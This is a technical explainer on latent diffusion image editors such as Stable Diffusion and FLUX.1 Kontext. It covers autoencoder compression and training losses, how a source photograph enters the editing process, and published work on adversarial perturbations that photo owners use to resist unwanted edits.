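# Latent diffusion image editing: why it works in a compressed space and which stage an attacker can target

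## The parts of a latent diffusion image editor

A latent diffusion image editor alters a picture according to a text prompt. It mostly operates on a compressed copy of the picture, called the latent, rather than on the pixels. An encoder produces the latent, a denoising network changes it over many small steps, and a decoder turns the result back into pixels. Stable Diffusion and Black Forest Labs' FLUX models work this way.

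Latent diffusion editors can fail on pictures that look ordinary. If someone first makes carefully chosen changes to the pixel values that are too small to notice, the edited image may look unrealistic, or the edit may not happen at all. Researchers call this an attack, although the person who does it is often the photograph's owner, trying to stop others from manipulating it.

### One photograph through the pipeline

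Suppose the source is a photograph of a white cow on a beach, 512 pixels square, and the prompt is "black cow on the beach". Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, use this example with Stable Diffusion 1.5. The design of that model goes back to Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, and so does most of the notation. The encoder E maps the photograph x to the latent z:

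z = E(x)

The photograph has height H, width W and three colour values per pixel. The latent is a smaller h × w grid with c numbers, called channels, at each position. The downsampling factor is f = H/h = W/w.

The *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card* gives f = 8 and c = 4. The photograph has 512 × 512 × 3 = 786,432 numbers, and its latent has 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384, which is 48 times fewer. Each 8 × 8 block of pixels has 192 colour values, which the latent represents with four numbers. The denoising network runs many times per edit, and each run needs less computation on a smaller array. The latent also keeps the layout of the picture, so a cow on the left of the photograph stays on the left of the latent.

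The encoder and decoder are trained separately from the denoising network. Rombach and colleagues train them together as an autoencoder, with a loss that favours reconstructions that resemble the original image and have realistic local texture. In the version that Stable Diffusion inherited, a small added penalty pulls the latent values towards a standard normal distribution. Variational autoencoders (VAEs) have the same kind of penalty, and the autoencoder is usually called "the VAE" in papers on image editing. After training, the autoencoder stays fixed and can be used with several denoising networks.

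Next comes noise. The noisy latent at time step t is

z_t = α_t z + σ_t n, with n drawn from N(0, I)

where α_t sets how much of the latent survives and σ_t how much random noise covers it. At small t the latent dominates; at the last step almost nothing but noise remains. (Papers usually call the noise ε, a letter that adversarial work also uses for the size of a perturbation. Writing n avoids the clash.)

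The denoising network n_θ, where θ stands for its weights, takes the noisy latent, the time step and the encoded prompt τ(y), and outputs an estimate of the noise. Training minimises the squared error of that estimate,

L = E ‖n − n_θ(z_t, t, τ(y))‖²

averaged over pictures, captions, time steps and draws of the noise. An estimate of the noise is also an estimate of the clean latent, since rearranging the noising formula gives (z_t − σ_t n_θ)/α_t. From heavy noise that estimate is poor. The sampler therefore moves only a little way towards it, lowers the noise level slightly and calls the network again. Salman and colleagues ran their model with 100 such steps.

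The prompt acts at every one of them. A text encoder turns the words into vectors, and cross-attention layers inside the denoising network mix these vectors into the latent by the rule

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

The queries Q come from positions in the latent, the keys K and values V come from the text, and d is the dimension of the vectors. Each position receives its own weighted average of the word vectors, so the word "black" can affect the cow without affecting the sand.

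When the noise is gone, the decoder D produces the finished picture in a single pass:

x̃ = D(z)

Even if the editor left z unchanged, the decoded image x̃ = D(E(x)) would be only a close copy of x, because compression discards some detail.

Newer editors change the network and the noising formula. *FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025) describes an editor that uses a diffusion transformer instead of Stable Diffusion's convolutional network, the U-Net. The transformer treats the latent as a sequence of small pieces called tokens. The editor's noising formula is a straight line between latent and noise, z_t = (1 − t)z + tn with t between 0 and 1, which is the older formula with α_t = 1 − t and σ_t = t. The network learns to predict the direction of that line, n − z, called the velocity. As before, a correct prediction gives the clean latent directly, as z_t − t(n − z).

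### How the source photograph gets in

Generating a picture from text alone starts from pure noise, while editing requires a source photograph. The stage at which the photograph enters the process determines what it can influence.

The simplest method adds noise to the source up to an intermediate time t₀ and then denoises from there. *SDEdit* (Meng, He and colleagues, 2021) does this to pixels, and a latent editor does the same to z. The method needs no new training, only a choice of t₀, which balances realism against faithfulness to the source. In a test that turned stroke paintings into photographs, Meng and colleagues measured realism by a statistical distance to real photographs and faithfulness by the squared distance to the painting. As t₀ rose, the outputs became more realistic and less faithful, and values between 0.3 and 0.6 worked well for reasonable inputs. They also prove that,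 for a network with bounded output, the squared distance between input and result stays with high probability under a limit that grows with the noise variance at t₀.

Too little noise leaves the cow white, while too much may erase the beach. The photograph is used only once, at the start, and mainly determines layout and broad colour. If someone has tampered with the latent z by shifting it by Δ, the noising formula scales the shift to α_t Δ and adds noise of size σ_t before the network receives it. With α_t = 0.6 and σ_t = 0.8, for instance, the network receives 60 per cent of the shift, obscured by noise of size 0.8. At t₀ = 1 it receives practically none of the shift.

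Inpainting also gives the editor a mask, a map of the region to repaint. In one example from Salman and colleagues, the source shows two men watching tennis, the mask protects only their heads, and the prompt describes a wedding. Meng and colleagues keep the area outside the mask matched to the source while denoising the rest as before. Rombach and colleagues train a network for inpainting and stack the conditioning information on the noisy latent as extra channels, position by position, so that the network has it at every step. In both methods, the source determines the kept area almost exactly and influences the repainted area only as context, such as the lighting or the angle of a neck that the new suit has to fit. If the editor blanks the masked region before encoding, this removes any perturbation there, so that, unlike under partial noising, only a perturbation in the kept area has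 an effect.

FLUX.1 Kontext edits images without a mask. Batifol and colleagues encode the source with the frozen autoencoder, cut the latent into tokens and append these reference tokens to those of the noisy canvas, so the transformer processes both in one sequence. Each token has a position label (time, row, column). Canvas tokens have time 0 and source tokens have time 1, which distinguishes the two images while keeping their rows and columns aligned. In their initial experiments, this worked better than the older method of stacking the source as extra channels. It also allows several sources, and a source can differ in size from the output. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2* (2025), the announcement of the successor model, gives a limit of ten reference images. A blog note on the earlier paper, also titled *FLUX.1 Kontext*, describes both models as having the same main pipeline, which encodes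 the reference image and then joins it to the noise latents.

*Copying as Defense* (Abdel Magid, Chun and colleagues, 2026) gives the sizes for Kontext. Its autoencoder also downsamples by 8, and the model packs each 2 × 2 block of latent positions into one token. A 512-pixel source therefore becomes a 32 × 32 grid of 1,024 tokens, each covering 16 × 16 pixels. The canvas adds another 1,024 tokens and the text encoder adds 512, so the source photograph makes up two fifths of the sequence.

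The reference tokens have no noise added to them, and every block of the transformer can draw on them at every denoising step. They can therefore supply details that partial noising destroys, such as the features of a particular face. How much they supply depends on attention. Abdel Magid and colleagues stress that each canvas token's attention weights on text, canvas and reference sum to one, so more weight on the reference leaves less for the other two. The reference can also influence the canvas indirectly, through the text tokens. They cite work on FLUX.2 in which text tokens absorb content from the reference within the first few blocks and carry it forward, even after the experimenters remove the reference from the computation.

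In all of these designs, the source image passes through the encoder before the denoising network uses it. A change to the photograph can therefore affect the denoising network only by changing E(x), even when the attack targets that network. FIBO Edit, one of the two editors that Abdel Magid and colleagues tested, is a partial exception. It takes a structured description as its prompt, which a separate vision-language model writes after examining the image, so a change to the photograph can also affect the denoising network through the prompt, without passing through the autoencoder.

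### Perturbation, budget and projected gradient descent

An adversarial perturbation is a change δ to an input, too small for people to notice, that makes a model behave wrongly. The usual way to make "small" precise is to cap the change to each pixel value:

x_adv = x + δ, with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The double bars with the infinity sign stand for the largest single entry of δ, and ε is the budget. Colour values usually run from 0 to 255, so papers state ε in 255ths. Salman and colleagues allow 16/255, so a value of 120 can become anything from 104 to 136.

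A perturbation's size alone has very little effect on the edit. When Salman and colleagues added uniform random noise of the same strength, the edits were almost identical to those of the untouched photographs. The perturbation has to point in a direction that the model is sensitive to, which the attacker finds by optimisation. The attacker chooses an objective L that should be high when the edit goes wrong, then searches within the budget for the δ that makes L largest. An encoder attack computes L from the latent, while a denoiser attack computes it from a quantity in the denoising network.

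Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the standard search. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the reference method for image classifiers. For the setting here, with η as the step size, one update reads

x′ ← clip(x + clip(x′ + η · sign(∇L(x′)) − x, −ε, ε), lowest value, highest value)

The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which changing each pixel value raises the objective. The sign function discards the gradient's magnitude, so every value moves up or down by the full step η. The inner clip returns any value more than ε from the original to the edge of that budget, and the outer clip keeps the picture within the valid colour range. If the attacker wants to minimise L, for example because it measures the distance to a chosen wrong latent, the plus sign in front of η becomes a minus.

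Salman and colleagues take 200 steps of 2/255, or two colour levels each. A pixel value of 120 whose gradient keeps pointing upwards reaches its limit of 136 after eight steps and stays there, while one that starts at 250 stops at 255, the maximum. Any pixel could cross its whole permitted range in sixteen steps, so most of the 200 go into working out which pixels should rise and which should fall. Abdel Magid and colleagues use 800 to 1,000 steps of less than one colour level each. They store the image at higher numerical precision than the model because rounding would otherwise erase the perturbation.

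The fast gradient sign method, which is older than PGD and needs less computation, takes a single step of size ε. That would be enough if L were linear, but in deep networks it isn't. Mądry and colleagues tested whether PGD gets stuck on small nearby peaks in the loss. They ran it on classifiers of handwritten digits and small photographs, restarting from as many as 100,000 random points around the same image. The runs ended in different places but at nearly the same loss, which led them to conjecture that no method relying on gradients alone will do much better. Their evidence concerns classifiers, where a high loss almost always means a wrong answer. In an editor, L is a stand-in that the attacker has chosen, and PGD may well raise it while the editor still produces a convincing black cow.

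The budget is also only a proxy for visibility, because perturbations with equal budgets can differ considerably in how much they spoil a photograph. Abdel Magid and colleagues compared four ways of perturbing photographs, all at ε = 12/255, and measured how far each result differed from the original using LPIPS, a learned metric on which 0 means identical. The averages ranged from 0.12 to 0.43.

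### Who perturbs, with what access, and what counts as success

Salman and colleagues and Abdel Magid and colleagues both study the case where the owner of a photograph perturbs and publishes it, and somebody else later downloads it and runs an editor on it. Abdel Magid and colleagues call the person who edits the "attacker" and treat the perturbation as a defence, whereas Salman and colleagues describe the owner as carrying out an "encoder attack". Below, "attack" always means the perturbation, whoever makes it.

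The owner perturbs the image once, before the editor acts, without knowing the prompt, the mask, the random seed or the model the editor might be using two years later. One way to handle the unknown prompt is to optimise the perturbation over many prompts. For a method whose objective depends on the text, Abdel Magid and colleagues sampled instructions from a pool of 60 during optimisation. The editor also has the perturbed file and can crop or compress it before use.

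Another possible motive is sabotage, where someone feeds an editing service pictures designed to make it produce bad results. The mathematics is the same, but a saboteur who uploads the pictures directly also writes the prompt, sees the result and can try again.

Both attacks need gradients, and computing gradients requires the model's weights. Having the weights is called white-box access, and Abdel Magid and colleagues list their dependence on it among the limitations of their method. An attacker may have this access to some models in a product family but not others. Black Forest Labs lets anyone download the weights of FLUX.2 [dev] but offers FLUX.2 [pro] as a hosted service. It has also published the autoencoder that underlies all the FLUX.2 models. If the hosted versions run that autoencoder unchanged, an attacker has white-box access to their encoder but not their denoising network,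 which is a strong practical reason to use encoder attacks where they work.

An attacker without the weights can build the perturbation on an available model and hope that it transfers. Transferred attacks tend to be weaker. Mądry and colleagues trained a classifier to resist attacks on small photographs, and it kept 46 per cent accuracy against their strongest white-box attacks and 64 per cent against transferred and other black-box ones. Because these figures are for a classifier, they do not show how much weaker a transferred attack would be against an editor.

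The two papers measure success differently. Salman and colleagues want edits that are unrealistic and unrelated to the source. They look for a random seed that gives a good edit of the clean photograph, reuse it on the perturbed one and score how much the two results differ. Because the seed is the same, they can fairly attribute a bad result to the perturbation. But a different result can still be a convincing forgery, and the procedure doesn't test what happens when an editor keeps trying new seeds on the perturbed photograph.

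Abdel Magid and colleagues use a vision-language model to compare the source, the output and the instruction. An edit passes only if it carries out the requested change, preserves identity and unrelated content, and has no major visual flaws. The edit success rate, which is the share of edits that pass, averaged 81.4 per cent on unprotected photographs. Nearly one edit in five therefore fails without any perturbation, and any claim of protection has to be measured against that baseline. I think this standard is closer to what an owner cares about, but it counts an output that follows the instruction and shows a stranger's face as a failed edit. Such a failure helps someone who fears impersonation more than it helps a photographer whose composition has been reused. A saboteur would be satisfied with any visibly bad output.

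The attacks so far change only the photograph x and leave the weights θ alone. An attacker can also change the model so that it misbehaves on unaltered photographs, or only on those that carry a certain mark. This requires control over training or over the copy of the weights that people download, and it affects every user of that copy. Salman and colleagues propose a benign use of the same method to keep photographs protected against future models. Developers would train each new model to treat today's perturbations as backdoor triggers. The plan depends on the developers' cooperation, whereas an owner can perturb a photograph against an existing open-weight model without it.

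## Why diffusion runs in a compressed space

The first diffusion models for images denoised pixels directly. Rombach and colleagues reduced the computation by running diffusion in a compressed latent space. They argue that most of the information in an image describes imperceptible detail, which a pixel-space model still processes at every denoising step. An autoencoder can remove that detail once, before diffusion starts.

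### Detail that nobody notices

The measurement behind the first claim comes from *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020), which treats a pixel-space model as a compression method. Suppose a sender has a picture and the receiver has only the trained model. The sender transmits noisy versions of the picture, from the noisiest to the cleanest. The receiver uses the model to predict each version from the one before, so the message only needs to contain what the model failed to predict. The last part of the message corrects the remaining errors to give the exact pixel values.

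On CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs 32 pixels square, all the instalments before the last took a total of 1.78 bits per colour value. By then the receiver's picture differed from the original by a root mean square of 0.95 levels on the 0–255 scale. The last instalment took another 1.97 bits, so just over half of the message corrected errors of about one colour level. Ho and colleagues call such errors imperceptible, which is hard to doubt at that size, though they didn't test it on viewers. The measurement doesn't show how much of the message would correct imperceptible errors in a photograph hundreds of pixels wide.

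Rombach and colleagues reuse these data and split what a generative model has to learn into two parts. Perceptual compression, which they give to the autoencoder, deals with fine detail and involves little knowledge of what the picture shows. Semantic compression, which they leave to the denoising network, deals with content and composition, such as a cow having four legs and standing on the sand.

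One objection to a separate compression stage is that it looks redundant, because changing the loss can already steer a diffusion model away from invisible detail. Ho and colleagues started from a loss that bounds the number of bits needed to encode an image. This loss gives errors at low noise levels a large weight, because small corrections use up many bits. With their settings, an error at the second-lowest of 1,000 noise levels counts about 27 times as much as an equal error at the highest. They then dropped the weights, which left the plain squared error that Stable Diffusion also uses. The encoding became slightly longer, going from 3.70 to 3.75 bits per value, but the images became much better. Their FID, a distance between generated and real images, fell from 13.51 to 3.17.

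Rombach and colleagues reply that the weights change what the network learns but not how much it computes. The network still processes every pixel, and training still needs gradients through all of them. They say training the most powerful pixel-space models takes 150 to 1,000 days on one V100, an Nvidia data-centre processor. Producing 50,000 pictures took about five days on the newer A100, or more than eight seconds per picture.

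Downsampling each side of a 512 × 512 photograph by a factor of 8 reduces 262,144 positions to 4,096. This cuts the computation in a convolutional layer of a given width by a factor of 64. An attention layer compares every position with every other, so its computation falls by a factor of up to 64², or 4,096. Ho and colleagues limited this computation in their U-Net by applying attention only where the network had shrunk the image to a 16 × 16 grid. Diffusion transformers use attention throughout, so later work such as *Deep Compression Autoencoder for Efficient High-Resolution Diffusion Models* (2024) looked for higher downsampling factors. The encoder and decoder add computation, but each runs only once per edit, while the denoising network may run 25 to 1,000 times.

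A second reason, from Dieleman's *Generative modelling in latent space* (2025), concerns texture. In a photograph of a dog in a field, people see grass rather than individual blades. They wouldn't notice if every blade were slightly different, but a change of the same size to the dog's eyes would be obvious. An autoencoder can therefore record that a region contains grass and leave the decoder to generate the blades, so the denoising network only has to learn where grass belongs. An original and its reconstruction often look identical side by side, but Dieleman suggests flipping between them in the same place, which shows how much the texture has changed.

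Image formats such as JPEG also discard detail that people can't see, but they are less suitable because they then remove the regularities that a denoising network relies on. JPEG's last stage, entropy coding, gives short codes to frequent patterns, and a small change in the picture can cause a much larger change in the code. A latent is less compact but easier to model. Dieleman calls such latents "advanced pixels". Displayed as colours, Stable Diffusion's latents look like noisy, low-resolution versions of the original pictures, in which the animals are still easy to identify.

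### What each training loss prevents

The autoencoder design comes from *Taming Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Rombach and Ommer, 2020). They generated images with a transformer that predicted the latent one piece at a time. This was practical only for short sequences, so they had to compress heavily, and they added two losses to keep the reconstructions convincing. Rombach and colleagues later kept the autoencoder but replaced the transformer with a diffusion U-Net. They could compress less because the U-Net can handle larger grids.

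Training needs a third network, the discriminator, which learns to tell originals from reconstructions. With C for the discriminator and x, z and x̃ as before, the objective is

min over E and D, max over C, of  L_rec(x, x̃) − L_adv(x̃) + log C(x) + L_reg(z)

Training adjusts the encoder E and decoder D to lower this quantity and the discriminator C to raise it. L_adv(x̃) is high when the discriminator classifies the reconstruction as an original. The discriminator is not used after training.

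The reconstruction term L_rec keeps the output close to the input. Its simplest form is the squared difference between pixel values, which produces blur when used alone. Suppose the latent doesn't determine whether a pixel belongs to a dark grain of sand, with value 40, or a bright one, with value 200, and both are equally likely. Guessing either value gives an average squared error of 12,800, while guessing 120 gives 6,400. The decoder therefore learns to output a grey that matches neither grain, and across a whole beach the grains disappear. Dieleman describes the same effect in terms of frequencies. Fine texture matters a good deal to the eye but contributes very little to the squared error of a natural image, so with this loss alone the latent would hold no texture.

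The perceptual loss corrects much of this. It passes both images through a frozen, pre-trained network and penalises differences between their features. A reconstruction without sand grains produces different features from the original, even if its average colour is right. Esser and colleagues used LPIPS as this loss, and Abdel Magid and colleagues later used the same metric to measure how visible their perturbations were. *MaskBit* (2024), which modernises this autoencoder, reports that the perceptual loss is crucial for bringing reconstructions statistically closer to real images. Larsen, Sønderby and colleagues had already trained a variational autoencoder on faces by comparing features from the discriminator instead of pixels, in *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric* (2016).

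The adversarial terms, L_adv(x̃) and log C(x), penalise reconstructions that look artificial. The discriminator scores small patches rather than the whole picture. For a 256-pixel image, the original version outputs a 30 × 30 grid of scores, according to *MaskBit*. A blurred patch of sand is easy to recognise as a reconstruction, so the decoder has to produce sharp grains, but these terms don't require the grains to be where they were in the photograph. Because the scores are local, they also provide little information about whether the composition makes sense, which the denoising network handles. Adversarial training can be unstable, and developers often switch it on only after the autoencoder has learned to reconstruct images roughly.

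Esser and colleagues describe the perceptual loss as a replacement for the squared error, but Dieleman lists a plain pixel loss among the standard losses for later autoencoders. He warns against omitting it because the other two losses depend on neural networks and are hard to optimise. The pixel loss stops training from settling on a bad solution that happens to satisfy them.

L_reg constrains the latent values, which the encoder could otherwise spread over an arbitrarily large range. That would interfere with diffusion, which adds noise of a fixed size. Noise of size 1, for example, hides a value of 0.5 quite well but barely hides a value of 500. Rombach and colleagues tried two remedies.

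In the first, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a spread s for every latent value, and training draws the value at random from that normal distribution. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty measures how far the distribution is from a standard normal one:

KL = ½(μ² + s² − 1 − ln s²)

At full strength, this penalty would leave the latent too little capacity for a good reconstruction, so Rombach and colleagues multiply it by about 10⁻⁶. A mean of 10 instead of 0 then adds 50 to the penalty but only 0.00005 to the loss. Dieleman thinks the penalty is far too weak to make the latents normally distributed, as papers often say it does, and that it mainly suppresses outliers and limits the overall scale. In some models, Rombach and colleagues also control the scale by dividing the latents by their measured standard deviation before training the denoising network.

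The second remedy is vector quantisation. The decoder replaces the vector at each latent position with the nearest entry in a learned list, the codebook, which limits how much information the latent can carry. With f = 4 and 8,192 entries, each position can carry at most 13 bits, so a 256 × 256 image must fit in about 53,000 bits, compared with 1.57 million uncompressed. The denoising network works on the latents before this replacement, while they are still continuous. Quantised autoencoders reconstructed images slightly less well than those with the KL penalty, but diffusion models that used quantised autoencoders sometimes produced better samples.

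No term directly limits how far the latent may move when the pixels change slightly, and encoder attacks take advantage of this.

Rombach and colleagues train the autoencoder first, then keep it fixed while they train the denoising network. Training both together would require balancing accurate reconstruction against ease of modeling, which conflict because a latent is easiest to model when it contains no information at all. On a dataset of celebrity faces, their model reached an FID of 5.11 (lower is better), compared with 7.22 for an earlier model whose developers had trained both parts jointly.

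### How much compression

To find the best downsampling factor, Rombach and colleagues trained six models on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to generate 256-pixel images of a given category. The factors were 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, where a factor of 1 means no autoencoder. Each denoising network had between 391 and 396 million parameters and trained for 2 million steps on a single A100 GPU.

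| f | Latent grid | Reconstruction FID | Typical pixel error (levels of 255) | Images per training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 × 256 | – | – | 7 |
| 2 | 128 × 128 | 0.16 | 7 | 9 |
| 4 | 64 × 64 | 0.58 | 11 | 40 |
| 8 | 32 × 32 | 1.14 | 18 | 64 |
| 16 | 16 × 16 | 5.15 | 23 | 112 |
| 32 | 8 × 8 | 31.83 | 34 | 112 |

The reconstruction columns show results for the autoencoders alone, without diffusion. The pixel errors are calculated from Rombach and colleagues' reported average peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a logarithmic measure of squared error.

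Models with downsampling factors of f = 1 and f = 2 improved slowly during training, while quality at f = 32 stopped improving after comparatively few steps. Factors from 4 to 16 gave a good balance between efficiency and image fidelity. After 2 million steps, the FID, where lower is better, was 38 points lower at f = 8 than at f = 1. Factors of 4 and 8 gave the best results when Rombach and colleagues also considered sampling speed.

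They attribute the slow progress at low factors to the denoising network still having to do most of the perceptual compression. At f = 32, the autoencoder discards information that the network can't recover. The table supports this, because a decoder whose reconstructions of real photographs already have an FID of 31.83 is unlikely to give much better results with generated latents. But the factor isn't the only cause, since another of their f = 32 autoencoders, with 64 channels per position and a KL penalty, achieved a reconstruction FID of 2.04.

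The 38-point gap is between models trained on very different numbers of images. Smaller latents leave room in memory for more images per step, so over 2 million steps the model at f = 8 processed 128 million images and the one at f = 1 only 14 million. A plot against computing time, up to 35 V100-days, looked similar. The sweep therefore compares results on a fixed compute budget, which was too small to come close to fully training the pixel-space model. It doesn't show that latents are easier to learn from per image. The FIDs also come from only 5,000 samples per model, so they aren't comparable with the usual published scores.

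The advantage is smaller against a fully trained competitor. ADM, then the leading pixel-space diffusion model, had an FID of 10.94 on ImageNet after 916 V100-days of training. A latent model with f = 4 reached 10.56 after 271 V100-days, plus 29 to train the autoencoder, which later models can reuse. With 250 denoising steps each, the latent model generated 0.7 images per second and ADM 0.12. So at about equal quality, training took about a third of the computing and sampling was nearly six times faster. On a dataset of bedroom photographs, ADM stayed ahead, with an FID of 1.90 against 2.95, but used about four times the computing.

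### Inpainting with and without an autoencoder

Rombach and colleagues also compared pixel-space and latent-space models on inpainting, which is closer to editing than generating an image from a category label. They used Places, a dataset of scenes, with artificial masks, and gave all the models the same number of parameters.

| | f = 1 (pixels) | f = 4 (KL version) |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures per second at 256 pixels | 0.26 | 0.97 |
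| Pictures per second at 512 pixels | 0.07 | 0.34 |
| Hours per training epoch | 20.66 | 7.66 |
| FID after six epochs | 24.74 | 15.21 |

At 512 pixels, one result took about 14 seconds in pixel space and 3 seconds in latent space. The speedup is nearly fivefold, well short of the sixteenfold drop in the number of positions.

The FID comparison is also fairer than the one in the sweep, because both models had trained for six epochs (passes over the training set) and so had processed the same number of images. The latent model still had the better FID, and it needed 46 hours, compared with 124 for the pixel-space model. Two other autoencoders with f = 4, both using vector quantisation, led to FIDs of 14.99 and 15.95, so the result doesn't depend on one particular autoencoder. Six epochs is early, though, and the pixel-space model might have caught up with longer training.

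Human judges preferred the latent model to LaMa, a specialised inpainting network that doesn't use diffusion, in 68 per cent of direct comparisons. These tests measured speed and how realistic the filled region looked. None of them used a text prompt, so they don't show whether an editor would turn a white cow black when asked.

These results were the original argument for the design. The main alternative at the time was a cascade, in which one diffusion model generated a small picture in pixels and others enlarged it. DALL-E 2 and Imagen 2 worked this way. After Stable Diffusion, most commercial developers switched to latents, including those of DALL-E 3 and Imagen 3. Pixel-space models have improved since, and by 2025 Dieleman thought they worked "pretty well" even at fairly high resolutions but still took too much computation. He also thinks better loss weightings have largely solved the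 old problem of models wasting capacity on invisible detail. If he is right, the first step of the 2021 argument is now much weaker, and the main reason to use latents is the saving in computation.

### The price in pixel accuracy

Rombach and colleagues concede that the autoencoder can limit performance on tasks that need pixel-level accuracy. They consider the loss of quality at f = 4 very small, but suspect that it already limits their super-resolution models, which enlarge a picture and restore its detail.

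Rombach and colleagues' super-resolution tests show how the loss from compression can go unnoticed. Judges saw a small picture and two enlarged versions for three seconds, and they preferred the latent model's version to a pixel-space diffusion model's 71 per cent of the time. Three seconds is enough to notice blur but hardly enough to check whether each detail is correct. On PSNR, which penalises wrong detail, a simple regression network scored 27.9 decibels and the latent model 24.4, although the regression network's pictures looked blurrier. Rombach and colleagues regard PSNR as a poor match for human perception because it favours blur over sharp detail in slightly the wrong place. They are surely right about a fantasy landscape, but if the detail is small print or the shape of somebody's eye, a sharp but wrong version may be worse than a blurred one.

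Stable Diffusion uses f = 8. With the KL penalty, the typical pixel error of a reconstruction rises from about 11 levels at f = 4 to about 16 at f = 8. The errors that Ho and colleagues called imperceptible were below one level, so their measurement can't justify compression this strong. The design depends instead on Dieleman's point about texture, that people see the same beach even if the grains of sand differ. An error of 16 levels is also as large as the largest perturbation that Salman and colleagues allow. The autoencoder can therefore change an untouched photograph as much as an attacker may change it beforehand, and the photograph can still look the same to a casual viewer.

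## What the choice of latent space does to editing quality and cost

When a model generates a beach from a text prompt, the grains of sand only have to look convincing, because there is no original to compare them with. Someone editing an image has the original and expects everything outside the edit to stay the same. Newer editing models therefore keep more detail in the latent than Stable Diffusion does. The extra detail tends to make the latent harder for the denoising network to learn, and much recent work on autoencoders tries to avoid this problem.

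In a technical comparison that accompanied FLUX.2, Black Forest Labs describes a trade-off between fidelity, compression and learnability. Fidelity is how closely the reconstruction D(E(x)) matches x. Compression reduces the size of the latent, and for a transformer the number of tokens matters most. Learnability is how easily a network learns to produce new latents. Researchers usually measure it by training the same denoising network on several kinds of latent and comparing the FIDs of the generated images.

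### Latent sizes in current editors

The table shows what several autoencoders keep of the 786,432 colour values in a 512×512-pixel photograph. The last two rows are versions of DC-AE, the autoencoder built for high downsampling factors in *Deep Compression Autoencoder for Efficient High-Resolution Diffusion Models*.

| Autoencoder | f | Channels | Numbers in the latent | Tokens | Numbers per token |
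|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 8 | 4 | 16,384 | – (U-Net) | – |
| FLUX.1 Kontext | 8 | 16 | 65,536 | 1,024 | 64 |
| FLUX.2 | 8 | 32 | 131,072 | 1,024 | 128 |
| FIBO Edit | 16 | 48 | 49,152 | 1,024 | 48 |
| DC-AE, f = 32 | 32 | 32 | 8,192 | 256 | 32 |
| DC-AE, f = 64 | 64 | 128 | 8,192 | 64 | 128 |

FLUX.1 Kontext reaches 1,024 tokens by packing latent positions together, while FIBO Edit gets the same number by shrinking the picture further in the encoder. FIBO Edit uses the autoencoder of Wan 2.2, a video model, on a single frame. Abdel Magid and colleagues report that this encoder shrinks each side by a factor of 16, so no packing is necessary. Kontext's latent has a third more numbers than FIBO Edit's and four times as many as Stable Diffusion's. FLUX.2's latent has twice as many as Kontext's, and its configuration file on Hugging Face lists 32 channels and 2 × 2 packing.

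The number of tokens largely determines how much compute a denoising step takes. With 256 tokens per image instead of 1,024, Kontext's whole sequence, including text, would shrink from 2,560 tokens to 1,024, and attention would compare 6.25 times fewer pairs of tokens. Pairs of image tokens alone would fall sixteenfold, but the overall saving is smaller because the number of text tokens stays the same. The saving grows with each additional reference image and with resolution; at 1,024 pixels square, each image takes 4,096 tokens in Kontext.

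Extra channels add almost no computing time. The transformer's first layer converts each token to the network's internal width, however many numbers the token started with, so later layers do the same amount of computation. DC-AE's developers trained DiT-XL, a standard diffusion transformer, on latents from both the FLUX.1 and the Stable Diffusion autoencoders. Training ran at 54 images per second with either one, although FLUX.1's latents are four times as large. Enough channels would make reconstructions nearly perfect, so designers limit them for reasons other than computing time.

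### Changes in regions nobody asked to edit

In Kontext, the decoder produces the whole output picture, including the parts that the prompt doesn't mention. Even with a perfect denoising network, a user whose prompt only concerns the cow gets back the beach as reconstructed in D(E(x)) instead of the beach in the photograph.

Batifol and colleagues measured the error from encoding and decoding 4,096 ImageNet photographs. Their PSNR scores correspond to a typical pixel error of about 14 levels out of 255 for Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, 13 for that of its successor SDXL, 8 for Stable Diffusion 3's and 7 for FLUX.1's. They attribute FLUX.1's result to its 16 channels and to more training compute.

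These averages are a poor guide to quality in faces and small print, where the same error does more damage. A letter eight pixels tall fits in one 8 × 8 block, and Stable Diffusion's four numbers for that block may not be enough to distinguish an "e" from a "c". The discriminator used in training doesn't help much, since it accepts any sharp, natural-looking stroke. FLUX.1 uses 16 numbers for the same block, and FLUX.2 uses 32.

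Small faces have the same problem. In one full-body photograph from Abdel Magid and colleagues, the face covers 49 of the 1,024 tokens, an area of about 112 × 112 pixels. Kontext represents that face's 37,632 colour values with 3,136 numbers, and Stable Diffusion would use 784.

Abdel Magid and colleagues used the face-recognition network ArcFace to compare faces before and after ordinary edits, without any perturbation. A similarity of 1 means a perfect match.

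| Editor | Close-up portraits | Full-body photographs |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Kontext | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| FIBO Edit | 0.94 | 0.84 |

Both editors preserved small faces less well. Limited latent detail could explain this, but the comparison doesn't isolate the autoencoder's effect. The full-body pictures are synthetic and came with different prompts, face recognition may be less reliable on small faces, and the denoising network can also alter a face. FIBO Edit also scored higher than Kontext in both columns, even though its latent is smaller. Both editors had success rates between 80 and 82 per cent on unperturbed photographs, so a difference of a third in latent size had no obvious effect on whether edits worked.

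An editor that uses a mask can copy the original pixels back outside the masked region. This removes the error from encoding and decoding there, but may leave a visible seam at the border. Kontext edits without a mask, so it has no record of which pixels the user wanted to keep.

Users often make several edits in a row, and each one passes the picture through the autoencoder again. Batifol and colleagues say that Kontext allows successive edits with "minimal visual drift", and illustrate this with a portrait that keeps its character, pose and clothing through three edits. The reconstruction scores, however, measure the error from only one pass. If each pass adds unrelated errors, the total grows with the square root of the number of passes, so FLUX.1's error of 7 levels would become about 14 after four edits. If each pass softens the same texture a little more, the errors add up directly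 and could reach 28. The error would stay at 7 if the autoencoder reproduced its own earlier output exactly. Users can avoid repeated passes by applying all their instructions to the original photograph in one edit.

### Why more detail makes the latent harder to learn

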